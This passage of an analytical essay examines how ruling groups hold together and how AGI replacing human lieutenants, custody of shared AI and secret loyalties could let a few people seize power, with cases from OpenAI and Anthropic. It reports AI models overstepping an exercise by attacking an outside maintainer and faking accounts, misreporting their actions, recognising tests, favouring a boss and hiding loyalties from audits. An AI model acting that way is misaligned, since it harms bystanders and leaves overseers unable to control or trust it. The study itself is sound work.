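|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | About 950 nobles in 1323, later over 2,000 | Lots, short terms, the Council of Ten | The Great Council | 500 years | Foreign conquest |
| Greek oligarchies | Perhaps 10–15% of male citizens | Secret votes, limits on display, exile | Fellow oligarchs, sometimes Sparta | From months to many decades | Often a member's defection |
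| Mexico's PRI | Thousands of officials | One six-year presidency | Each new president | 71 years | Lost an election |
| Gulf families | Dozens to thousands of princes | Shared ministries | Senior princes | Decades | Most continue; Saudi Arabia's narrowed from 2017 |
| Soviet Union after 1964 | About a dozen leaders, 200–300 on the Central Committee | Divided posts, secure jobs | The leaders and the Central Committee | 27 years | Reform, a failed coup and collapse |
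| China after Mao | Five to nine leaders, about 200 on the Central Committee | Term limits and retirement ages | Party veterans | About 30 years | Narrowed to one man |

In two of these cases, China and Saudi Arabia, the power-sharing arrangement failed and one man took control after the people who enforced it had died. Venice avoided this because a council of hundreds enforced its arrangement, and the council replaced its members a few at a time.

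### Threats, wealth and luck

Fear of unrest or a shared history of violence, rather than these devices, may have held the groups together. Dan Slater's *Ordering Power* (2010) argues that elites in Malaysia and Singapore accepted strong central rule because they feared unrest from below. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) argues that regimes born in violent revolution last unusually long because years of war leave them with a united elite and a loyal army. This fits China and the Soviet Union fairly well, since both collective leaderships began with people who had lived through war and terror and broke down under a younger generation. It fits the PRI poorly in its later decades, when the party faced no comparable enemy.

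Genoa, like Venice, was a rich trading republic, and the two cities fought several wars against each other, so each had a dangerous enemy. But Molinari notes that Genoa's clans were stronger than Venice's and cooperated less, and that Genoa more than once had to call in an outside authority to keep order. A foreign threat and extensive trade were evidently not enough to prevent infighting. The comparison does not prove that Venice's rules made the difference, though, because its weaker clans may have made such rules easier to adopt and keep.

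Among the monarchies that Herb studied, Iraq, Libya and Iran were all exporting oil when their kings fell, so oil wealth alone was not enough to keep a ruling family in power. Oil money helps a family pay off disappointed princes, but wealth can also give people more to fight over, so its effect probably depends on who controls it. In Venice, nobles could take part in the galley trade only while the nobility held power, so even a poor or frustrated noble had something to protect.

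Luck is harder to rule out, because people remember Venice better than the oligarchies that failed quickly. Most self-governing cities in northern Italy fell under a single lord during the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Simonton finds that oligarchy became less common in Greece over the classical period, and that democracy had largely replaced it by the end of the third century BC.

If 1,000 oligarchies each had a 5% chance of collapsing every year, about 77 would last 50 years and six would last a century, even if none had any special means of preventing collapse. A Greek oligarchy that survived for two generations may simply have been lucky, and so may the Soviet and Chinese leaderships, which lasted about 30 years each. But the chance that even one of the 1,000 would last 500 years, as Venice's did, is less than one in a hundred million, so Venice's yearly risk must have been far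 lower than 5%.

Similar power-sharing arrangements have also failed. Argentina's officers divided the ministries and agreed to rotate the presidency, and their regime lasted seven years. After Josip Broz Tito died in 1980, Yugoslavia had a collective presidency whose eight members each chaired it for a year in turn. In May 1991 Serbia and its allies refused to let the Croatian member take his turn, and the country was at war within weeks.

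### How many people each device needs

Most of these devices would not work in a group of five. Venice's procedure for choosing a doge required at least 45 families, because one of its committees had 45 members, each from a different family. The rules for the Council of Ten required at least 20 men, because members had to sit out the year after they served.

A secret ballot also loses much of its value in a small group. If five men vote on whether to exile one of them and the result is four to one, the victim knows how everybody voted. In a council of 500, he would learn very little about how any individual voted.

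If a group of five followed Mexico's rule of one six-year term per president, the last member would wait 24 years for his turn, and he might reasonably doubt that the others would still honour the deal. Shorter terms would help, but Mexico's party did not rely on members taking turns as president. It had thousands of lesser jobs to offer people who would never hold that office.

Even in the Soviet Union and China, where about a dozen people or fewer made the main decisions, others could remove those at the top. The Central Committee could vote a Soviet leader out of his post, as it had with Khrushchev, and party veterans oversaw China's Standing Committee and could remove its members. A large voting body is not enough to restrain a leader, however. Nearly 3,000 delegates voted on Xi's term limit, and they offered no resistance because the party leadership largely controlled who became a delegate.

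The highest council of the United Arab Emirates, made up of the hereditary rulers of its seven emirates, comes closest to a small ruling group that has lasted. The federation has held together since the early 1970s. Abu Dhabi is much richer than the other emirates and has always supplied the president. But each ruler has his own family, government and territory, which his colleagues could not take over just by outvoting him. Members of a junta, by contrast, usually have only the posts and troops the regime has given them, and a colleague who wins control of the regime can reassign them.

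## Replacing human lieutenants with AI

The arrangements that kept ruling groups together, such as Venice's lotteries and Mexico's six-year presidency, were ways of managing people the rulers needed. *AGI and Lock-in* considers what would happen if rulers no longer needed them. It assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

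Essential supporters such as the army may turn on a regime or choose not to stop others from overthrowing it. This danger would disappear if AGI systems that shared the regime's goals did those supporters' work. Rebels can also win even when all the regime's supporters resist them, but *AGI and Lock-in* calls this implausible if the regime is far stronger than the population. The argument holds only if AI can do the whole job, including the use of force, if it obeys reliably, and if the ruler needs no human group to keep the AI running.

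Svolik's figures give a rough upper limit on how much this could matter. If loyal machines had prevented every removal by insiders, popular uprising or public pressure, only the 36 removals by assassination or foreign intervention would remain, or 12% of the total. The true effect would be smaller, because some of the insiders were the ruler's equals rather than his subordinates, and a ruler who survives one threat may later fall to another.

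Soldiers and police also restrain a ruler without overthrowing him, because they can refuse particular orders. A ruler who expects refusals may decide not to order a massacre, and he has reason to treat his recruits' communities fairly well. Some governments with oil money no longer depend on taxpayers, but they still depend on soldiers. The kings of Iraq and Libya had oil, but their own officers overthrew them.

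### Commanders and advisers

Jadid had to give somebody the defence ministry, and Assad used it to overthrow him. A ruler whose AI forces had singular loyalty to him could command them directly. The guardianship dilemma would then disappear, because making the forces stronger would no longer make them more dangerous to him. A general may rebel because he wants to rule, but an AI system whose only goal is to carry out the ruler's orders would have no reason to replace him. It would also keep obeying him in a crisis, whereas Romania's army stood aside in December 1989.

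A ruler might benefit from automating only part of the army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The units closest to the ruler are therefore the most important to replace. In Niger in 2023, for example, the commander of the presidential guard overthrew the elected president.

AI could also end the trade-off between able advisers and loyal ones. In Egorov and Sonin's model, that trade-off exists because the opposition can bribe an adviser to hide a threat. Removing the bribes has a large effect in the earlier example:

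| How often the adviser's signal is right | Chance that the ruler falls, if the opposition can bribe the adviser | Chance that the ruler falls, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2% |
| 100% | 16% | 0% |

A ruler was safer with less able human advisers, but if AI advisers could not be bribed, he should choose the most able ones available. The same would apply to generals, so a dictator like Stalin could have a competent army without fearing that it would turn on him.

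### Supporters who must be paid

In selectorate theory's terms, AI that did the supporters' work would reduce W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, but not necessarily S, the pool they come from. The simplified version of the theory does not predict that a ruler who needed only one person would spend very little on loyalty, though one might expect it to.

With the same budget of 100 and equally patient supporters, the ruler's total yearly cost is 100 divided by (10 − 9 × W/S). The ruler himself does not count towards W:

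| Supporters needed (W) | Pool (S) | Defector's chance of keeping his place | Yearly pay per supporter | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 2.6 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 5.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Cutting the number of supporters from five to one saves the ruler only 2.5 a year, because a challenger can now offer his entire first-year budget to the one supporter he needs. The total depends on the ratio W/S, and automation could shrink S, the pool of potential supporters, as well as W. An army has many colonels who could do another colonel's job, but very few people may understand the system that replaces them. If only one person can keep it running, any new ruler will need that person too, so the operator risks nothing by defecting and the current ruler has to offer him everything.

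A ruler can stop paying for loyalty only when W, the number of supporters he needs to stay in power, reaches zero. Until then, automating most of his government may shrink his total payroll but make the last lieutenant he needs cost more.

### Engineers and data-centre operators

The last lieutenants would probably be technical staff, because an AI system needs electricity, working chips, repairs and someone able to update it. A ruler needs *custody* of the system, meaning practical control over whom it obeys, who can change it and who can shut it down. His staff may have more of this control than he does, especially if he doesn't understand how the system works.

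An operator who can shut down the data centre running a ruler's AI can go on strike or let the ruler fall at a critical moment, but cannot easily rule in the ruler's place. An engineer who can change whose orders the AI follows might be able to take over without persuading anyone, whereas Assad needed officers who would follow him and Octavian had to win over Lepidus's legions.

The ruler could require several engineers to approve any change, but this has a price. Suppose he employs five:

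| Approvals needed for a change | Engineers needed to hijack the system | Engineers needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A rule that protects a leader from one traitor makes it easier for a few people to block urgent repairs. The leader could reduce the operators' power by running copies of the AI system at many sites, so that no single site is essential. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends copying to protect the system against accidents and attacks. But every extra site gives someone another chance to steal a copy or tamper with it.

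Technical staff could also lose their jobs to AI. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, companies may replace their human researchers, leaving perhaps only senior leaders with access to the most capable systems. The ruler's dependence on engineers would then be temporary. But he would have to trust AI to maintain and improve AI, and few people would be left who could tell him if something had gone wrong.

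### Physical force and the period of transition

A ruler needs physical force as well as advice to hold a city. Forethought acknowledges that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A low hourly cost would help a ruler only if the robots could do the work, including fighting people who were trying to destroy them.

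If AI replaced the people running the ministries and the secret police before it replaced soldiers, the ruler would still depend on whoever commanded his human troops. He might be able to watch that commander more closely than any earlier ruler could, but he would have fewer human allies to set against the commander. Rulers have often relied on such rivalries for protection.

The officers would also expect to be replaced. In Sudduth's model, officers rebel when their chance of success is higher now than it will be later, and full automation would reduce their later chance almost to zero. Suppose a coup has a 30% chance today and success would be worth 80 to them. Rebelling then has an expected value of 24, so the ruler must offer at least that much for them to accept retirement. He can pay it in advance, but a promised pension is worth little because nobody can make him pay it once the machines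 are in place. Hemedti faced a similar prospect when Sudan's army wanted to absorb his forces within two years, which led to war.

This makes the transition dangerous for a ruler who announces it, but he may not have to. Forethought expects competition between countries to push armed forces towards automation, so officers might support each step to keep up with a foreign enemy. By the time they recognised the threat to themselves, a coup might already be too unlikely to succeed. In Svolik's account, a ruler's allies make the same mistake when they let a series of small power grabs pass.

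### Whether present AI systems obey

Forethought does not expect AI to be singularly loyal by default. Governments and companies will face pressure to make their systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in the armed forces. In one of its scenarios, a country in a crisis rushes to deploy military robots. Developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but haven't settled which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. A dictator who controls the courts and the press would probably meet less resistance than an elected president.

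Even if everyone agreed whom an AI system should obey, it might not obey reliably. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this problem as unsolved, but says that enough time and effort would probably produce an adequate solution. Developers could give AI fewer competing desires than people have, test it in simulated emergencies, and perhaps learn to read its thoughts directly.

In a July 2026 test, one leading system fell far short of that standard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a hacking exercise on a simulated network to Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model had access to the real internet and tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in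 AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. They had put the instruction in a summary of the model's earlier work, where developers would not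 usually put such limits.

They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Six of the eight tried to attack an outsider at least occasionally. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, but Astra's behaviour is harder to interpret because it usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was probably biased towards completing its assigned task, though their evidence is indirect. It was not disloyal as Assad was, so a ruler with such a system would have more to fear from excessive zeal than from defection. If he ordered it to secure the capital, it might attack a garrison he wanted to leave alone, and so start a fight with an ally. The same bias might lead it to conclude that the garrison was a legitimate target, which would make the mistake harder to catch for anyone monitoring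 its reasoning.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a later model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised concerns during testing. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in the tests, the model could exceed a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done.

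Inaccurate reports would be a serious problem for a ruler who had replaced his advisers with AI. The figures for an adviser who cannot be bribed are based on the assumption that he always passes on what he knows, and GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not always do so, even without a bribe. OpenAI's human researchers noticed the problem, and the company could delay a product. A ruler who had dismissed his engineers might not notice it, and one who was fighting a war might deploy the system anyway.

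These cases are good evidence that a ruler could not safely hand his security forces to the AI of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about later systems. The tests of Mythos 5 covered only hacking exercises, and Claude models released after it attempted such attacks in at most 1% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of this apparently rapid progress was real, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment.

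Uncertainty about whether AI systems can recognise tests weakens one reason for expecting them to be more trustworthy than people. A ruler could stage a thousand fake coups to see whether his AI systems stayed loyal, which he could never do with his generals. But if the systems recognised the fake coups, their good behaviour would reveal little about how they would act in a real one.

Copies of one system might also fail together. If each of 1,000 human commanders had a 1% chance of disobeying an order, and they decided independently, about ten would disobey and the others could stop them. With 1,000 copies of the same AI, a 1% chance of disobedience could mean a 1% chance that they all disobeyed at once.

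*AGI and Lock-in* suggests asking many systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge a decision and following the majority. If nine systems each made mistakes independently 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one decision in 1,000. The vote would not correct a flaw that all nine acquired in training.

If AI stopped obeying a ruling group, power would not necessarily return to the public. Forethought warns that someone could seize power using AI that was pretending to be loyal, and keep that power only until the AI took over.

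### One ruler or several

The case for stability is strongest when there is a single ruler. If he has an AI system that does everything his lieutenants did and reliably obeys him, he faces almost no threat from below. He would still age, unless medicine prevented it, and foreign enemies with similar systems could defeat him.

A junta that relies on loyal AI must also decide whom the AI should obey when the junta's members disagree. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could preserve goals such as doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. That goal does not specify what the AI should do if two members of a three-person junta want the third arrested and he objects.

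The members could tell the system to follow the majority, but this might make a group of three less stable. In the model of elimination, the weakest man refuses to help expel a colleague because his stronger partner would then expel him. If the system gave each man one vote, neither of two survivors could expel the other. Any two members could therefore remove the third without fear of being next, and without having to persuade any soldiers.

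Automation also makes colleagues less useful to one another. Juntas share power partly because each member brings troops or officials who would not work for the others. If one AI system did all that work, a member without control of it would have nothing to withhold. AI that reliably follows orders could therefore reduce the risk of regime collapse while making power more likely to narrow to fewer members. In Argentina, senior officers kept Videla to the junta's rotation agreement. If AI had replaced those officers, his fellow commanders could have enforced the agreement only if they had some control over the AI.

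## Fights for control inside AI companies

No junta has yet had to decide whom a shared AI system should obey. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies, where small groups of founders and directors have fought over who is in charge. These were legal contests in which the losers risked their jobs rather than their lives, and either side could go to court, which the members of a junta cannot do. These disputes are therefore weak evidence of how long a small group would keep power over a country. They are better evidence of what makes people in this position stop trusting one another, and of how much their staff can influence the outcome.

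### OpenAI, November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, by majority vote. The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year and the others did not replace them, which cut the number of votes needed from five to four.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, described the planning in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He then gave the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

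The four directors also had a reason to hurry. Helen Toner, an outside director, later said that Altman had been trying to get her off the board. If an ally of his had replaced her, the board would have split three to three. The directors acted legally, but they had much the same motives for secrecy and speed as officers planning a coup.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman on a video call. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

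On Saturday investors and executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back and resign. He went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

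On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened in an open letter to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. But Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the new three-member board, and Altman had to accept an independent review and wait until March 2024 for a board seat. According to Stokel-Walker, the review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

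### Why the staff could overrule the board

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last because OpenAI was worth little without its researchers and engineers, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. Investors also pressured the board, but Microsoft's job offer probably mattered more because it made the staff's threat credible. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so employees who moved there could have continued much the same work.

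The public letter also overcame the free-riding problem, because signing became safer with every new name. An employee who protests alone may lose his job, but a company can hardly dismiss 90% of its staff. Employees also had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion and the crisis put the sale at risk. The board needed the staff's work, but Sutskever, who had spent a year judging the board's mood, testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

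The result would probably have been different if the board could have replaced the employees who signed. At most about 70 had not. If each of those 70 could have supervised AI systems doing the work of ten colleagues, the company could in principle have kept running without those who signed.

Replaceable staff would thus have helped the directors restrain a powerful leader. OpenAI's staff protected the chief executive from the only body that could dismiss him, although people usually think of staff as a check on whoever is in charge. Automation would have helped whichever side the AI obeyed. Altman's dismissal on the Friday would have been final if the AI had taken instructions from the board, but if it had obeyed only him, he could have ignored the dismissal until a court forced him out.

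AI companies are working towards that kind of automation. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, is to have AI improve itself. If that works, a letter from 90% of the staff would be a much weaker threat.

Timoneda and co-authors found that failed coups tend to strengthen dictators, and the failed attempt to dismiss Altman may have strengthened him. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati that September. But Altman has nothing like a dictator's personal control. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

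California's attorney general is a party to the agreement that set these terms, so an outside authority has a role in enforcing them. It is uncertain how well they would work in a crisis, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The terms may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public.

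### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and lost an earlier fight for control of it. In 2017 the founders planned a for-profit company to raise more money, and Musk wanted to run it and hold a majority stake. In emails that became public through his lawsuit, he said he expected to have control at first but that this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman answered that the plan would let him end up with absolute control over any AGI the company built. Musk had told them he did not want that, but they doubted him because he had bargained so hard for control. In the same message they asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman.

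Musk's colleagues faced a commitment problem. Nobody could have made him give up control later, so they would not let him have it. He left the board in February 2018.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back after he had put $38 million into OpenAI, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The other founders said he had known of their plans all along, PBS reported. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Free Press Journal.

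The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. OpenAI had argued that he had three years to bring one of his claims and two years to bring another. By waiting, Musk lost his right to a hearing on what the others had done, although the delay did not weaken him in the way it weakens the allies in Svolik's model.

### Leaving to start a rival

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues left at the end of 2020, and others followed early the next year. They founded Anthropic in January 2021. Musk started an AI company, xAI, in 2023, and Sutskever and Murati each founded one after leaving OpenAI. By the end of 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders still worked there.

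Most of OpenAI's founding group had left, but both sides of the 2020 and 2021 split remained influential. Those who stayed released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The two groups nearly reunited during the crisis of November 2023. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger that weekend, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge.

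The fights inside OpenAI were probably less bitter because people who disliked its direction could leave instead of trying to take it over. Their departures also removed some of the people who might have restrained Altman. But leaving is attractive only to people who can take something valuable with them. AI researchers could take their knowledge and find investors, whereas most members of a junta would leave with nothing. If a group's power came to depend on one AI system that nobody could afford to rebuild, its members would also leave with nothing, and might prefer to stay and fight.

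### Anthropic's written bargain

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, describes two bodies that share control of the company. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and can remove four of the board's seven directors. A separate company, owned by seven co-founders, holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

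*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how their share votes. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. If the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days, the share ceases to exist.

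| Clause | Failure it guards against | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust elects most directors | A leader nobody can remove | The trustees |
| A majority of the founders directs the 50.1% share | One founder outgrowing the rest | The other founders |
| In a deadlock, the share follows the public's votes | Paralysis between equal factions | Public shareholders |
| The founders' control ends if fewer than three remain for 90 days | Narrowing to one or two people | The trust and public shareholders |

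The 90-day rule guards against the shrinking that Tullock described. If only three founders were left, two of them could not gain by driving out the third, because they would soon lose their 50.1% of the vote. But the group could still narrow from seven to three, and two of those three could then direct that share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders may also name confidential, ranked successors. If a successor counted towards the three, the rule would protect the third founder much less.

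The deadlock rule gives quarrelling founders a reason to compromise, because outsiders will decide the matter if they do not. Argentina's commanders had no such rule.

Whether the trust can restrain the founders depends heavily on its trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust therefore has to act mainly through the directors it picks.

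Anthropic's trust has not always been prompt in using even its power to choose directors. One of its four board seats had been empty since May when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the company's rules in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

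Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and his staff defeated the board, even though their alliance had no formal standing. At Anthropic, employees hold a class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited matters.

Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, as The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* observes. The new voting rules cannot explain this, because they did not exist for most of that time. The founders had already left OpenAI together, two of them are brother and sister, and fast growth has given all of them a reason to stay.

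Ben Mann, who also left OpenAI and has been at Anthropic since its founding, has no say in how the founders' share is voted. His exclusion probably does not reflect a recent quarrel, though it looks like a narrowing of the group. Dina reports that Amodei was already speaking of seven co-founders in 2024.

If the founders, trustees or shareholders disagreed about what these clauses required, the courts of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, could settle the dispute. But a court can enforce the clauses only while the state is stronger than the people it is ruling against, and sufficiently powerful AI could change that. The clauses also cover votes and board seats, not custody of the AI. Frazier had seen nothing in the filing that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

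## Control of a shared AI system and the incentive to strike first

Anthropic's clauses settle who votes and who chooses the directors. Rulers who shared an AI system would also have to agree on who had custody of it, and no court would be strong enough to hold them to the answer. Custody has at least four parts, which different people could hold:

| Part of custody | What it lets a member do | What it does not give him |
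|---|---|---|
| The hardware and the trained model | Keep the system running, or deny it to the others | The system's obedience |
| Authority to change the system | Decide whom later versions will obey | Command of the present version |
| First place in the order of whom to obey | Command the system today | Protection against a change to that order |
| Power to shut the system down | Stop everybody from using it | Any way to use it himself |

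A member whose orders the AI system puts first could tell it to build a successor that is loyal only to him. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, says this would probably not be illegal. A system that follows the law might therefore go along with it. The member could then make his temporary priority permanent, much as Stalin turned an administrative job into control of his party.

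A member who can shut the system down has a veto over its use. He can stop a colleague from using it against him, but if AI has replaced the army, shutting it down also disarms the whole group.

Whose orders the system puts first may also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials, asking them to recommend investments for a fictional company that would cost money at first and pay off later. The models tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even at the company's expense. Recommending an investment that suits the boss is far less serious than helping him arrest a colleague. But a system that formally served a whole council might similarly come to favour the member who gave it daily instructions.

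### Why the conflict may move instead of ending

A ruler with loyal AI has less to fear from his lieutenants, but he becomes more dangerous to them and to his colleagues because, as Forethought warns, he could replace even his closest allies. In an ordinary junta, a leader who removes one colleague still needs others to help him govern, so most of them can hope to keep their positions. None of them could count on staying if AI could do all their work.

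If a small ruling group shared control of an AI system, each member's safety would depend on preventing anyone else from taking sole control of it. Members who once competed for regiments and ministries would have at least as strong a reason to compete for control of the system.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) doubt that a state would stay internally stable after winning a race to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. Whoever controlled the system could subvert any existing political or military authority, so a contest for control could end quickly in a "snap coup". The person who seized control might not be one of the rulers, but an engineer or outside hacker who tampered with the system.

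Amadori and colleagues make this point briefly and without historical cases. They assume that control of the system can change hands all at once, and that the system does nearly everything that matters. Assad took about two years to overthrow Jadid after their quarrel came into the open. If human soldiers still guarded the capital, or custody of the system were divided among several people, a takeover using AI might also be slow enough for colleagues to notice.

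In one passage of *AI 2027*, the American government has merged the country's leading AI companies, and a group of executives and officials jointly oversees the most capable system. The system's instructions are vague about which of them it should obey. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, though they put it to themselves in more respectable terms, such as "We have to act before he does."

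In the story, nobody acts. Some of the people who could act have scruples. Others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI would betray them. The AI also reasons in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty easier to detect. The would-be plotters decide to wait for a better opportunity.

The reasoning is plausible, although a story cannot show what real executives and officials would do. Mistrust gives them a motive to strike before a rival can, but also to wait, because a partner may expose them.

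### Secret loyalty and suspicion

A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden obedience to someone other than the person or body it is supposed to serve. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds the condition that someone caused this intentionally.

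Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models in ways that escape audits based only on behaviour. They also mention a commercial model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is a less clear example of a secret loyalty, because a model could develop this behaviour without anyone intending it.

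*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors do somewhat better when they know whom a model might secretly favour, but that their detection rate is still low. Members of a small ruling group would have a similar advantage, because they would have only a few people to suspect.

An audit that finds nothing does not end suspicion. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance that his colleague has secretly captured their shared system. An audit would detect a capture 40% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, he should still think the chance is 13%. If the audit could detect a capture 90% of the time, the same result would reduce the chance to about 2%.

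*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, like *AI 2027* a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes an oversight committee whose members believe they share control of an AI system that really serves one man. Rival executives distrust him and have their own AI check the system. The tests find nothing, but the executives remain unconvinced, and the rest of the committee attributes their doubts to envy.

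The rivals in that story are right, but they would have doubted an innocent man just as much. He could not have proved his innocence beyond what the tests could detect. He would also have known that powerful colleagues suspected him and might act on it, giving him a reason to act against them. So suspicion of a secret loyalty can break up a group even when no secret loyalty exists.

### A game with two rulers

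A simple game shows how much suspicion it takes to make striking first worthwhile. Two co-rulers share spoils worth 1. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. A fight destroys a share *d* of the spoils, and the winner takes what is left. If only one of them strikes, he wins with probability *p*. If both strike, each is equally likely to win.

Suppose a lone attacker wins 60% of the time and a fight destroys a quarter of the spoils. One ruler's average results are then:

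| | If his colleague holds back | If his colleague strikes |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| He strikes | 0.45 | 0.375 |

If he expects his colleague to hold back, he does better by holding back (0.5) than by striking (0.45). If he expects an attack, he does better by striking (0.375) than by holding back (0.3). Peace and war are therefore both *equilibria*, meaning that neither man could do better by changing only his own choice. Peace is better for both, but each will choose it only if he trusts the other enough.

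In this example, a ruler should strike if he thinks the chance that his colleague will strike is above 40%. In general, peace is an equilibrium only if *p*(1 − *d*) is no more than 0.5, and the level of suspicion at which a ruler should strike is (1 − 2*p*(1 − *d*)) / *d*. Small changes in the odds can lower it a great deal:

| Lone attacker's chance of winning (*p*) | Share destroyed (*d*) | Suspicion above which a ruler should strike |
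|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 40% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 25% | He should strike whatever he expects |
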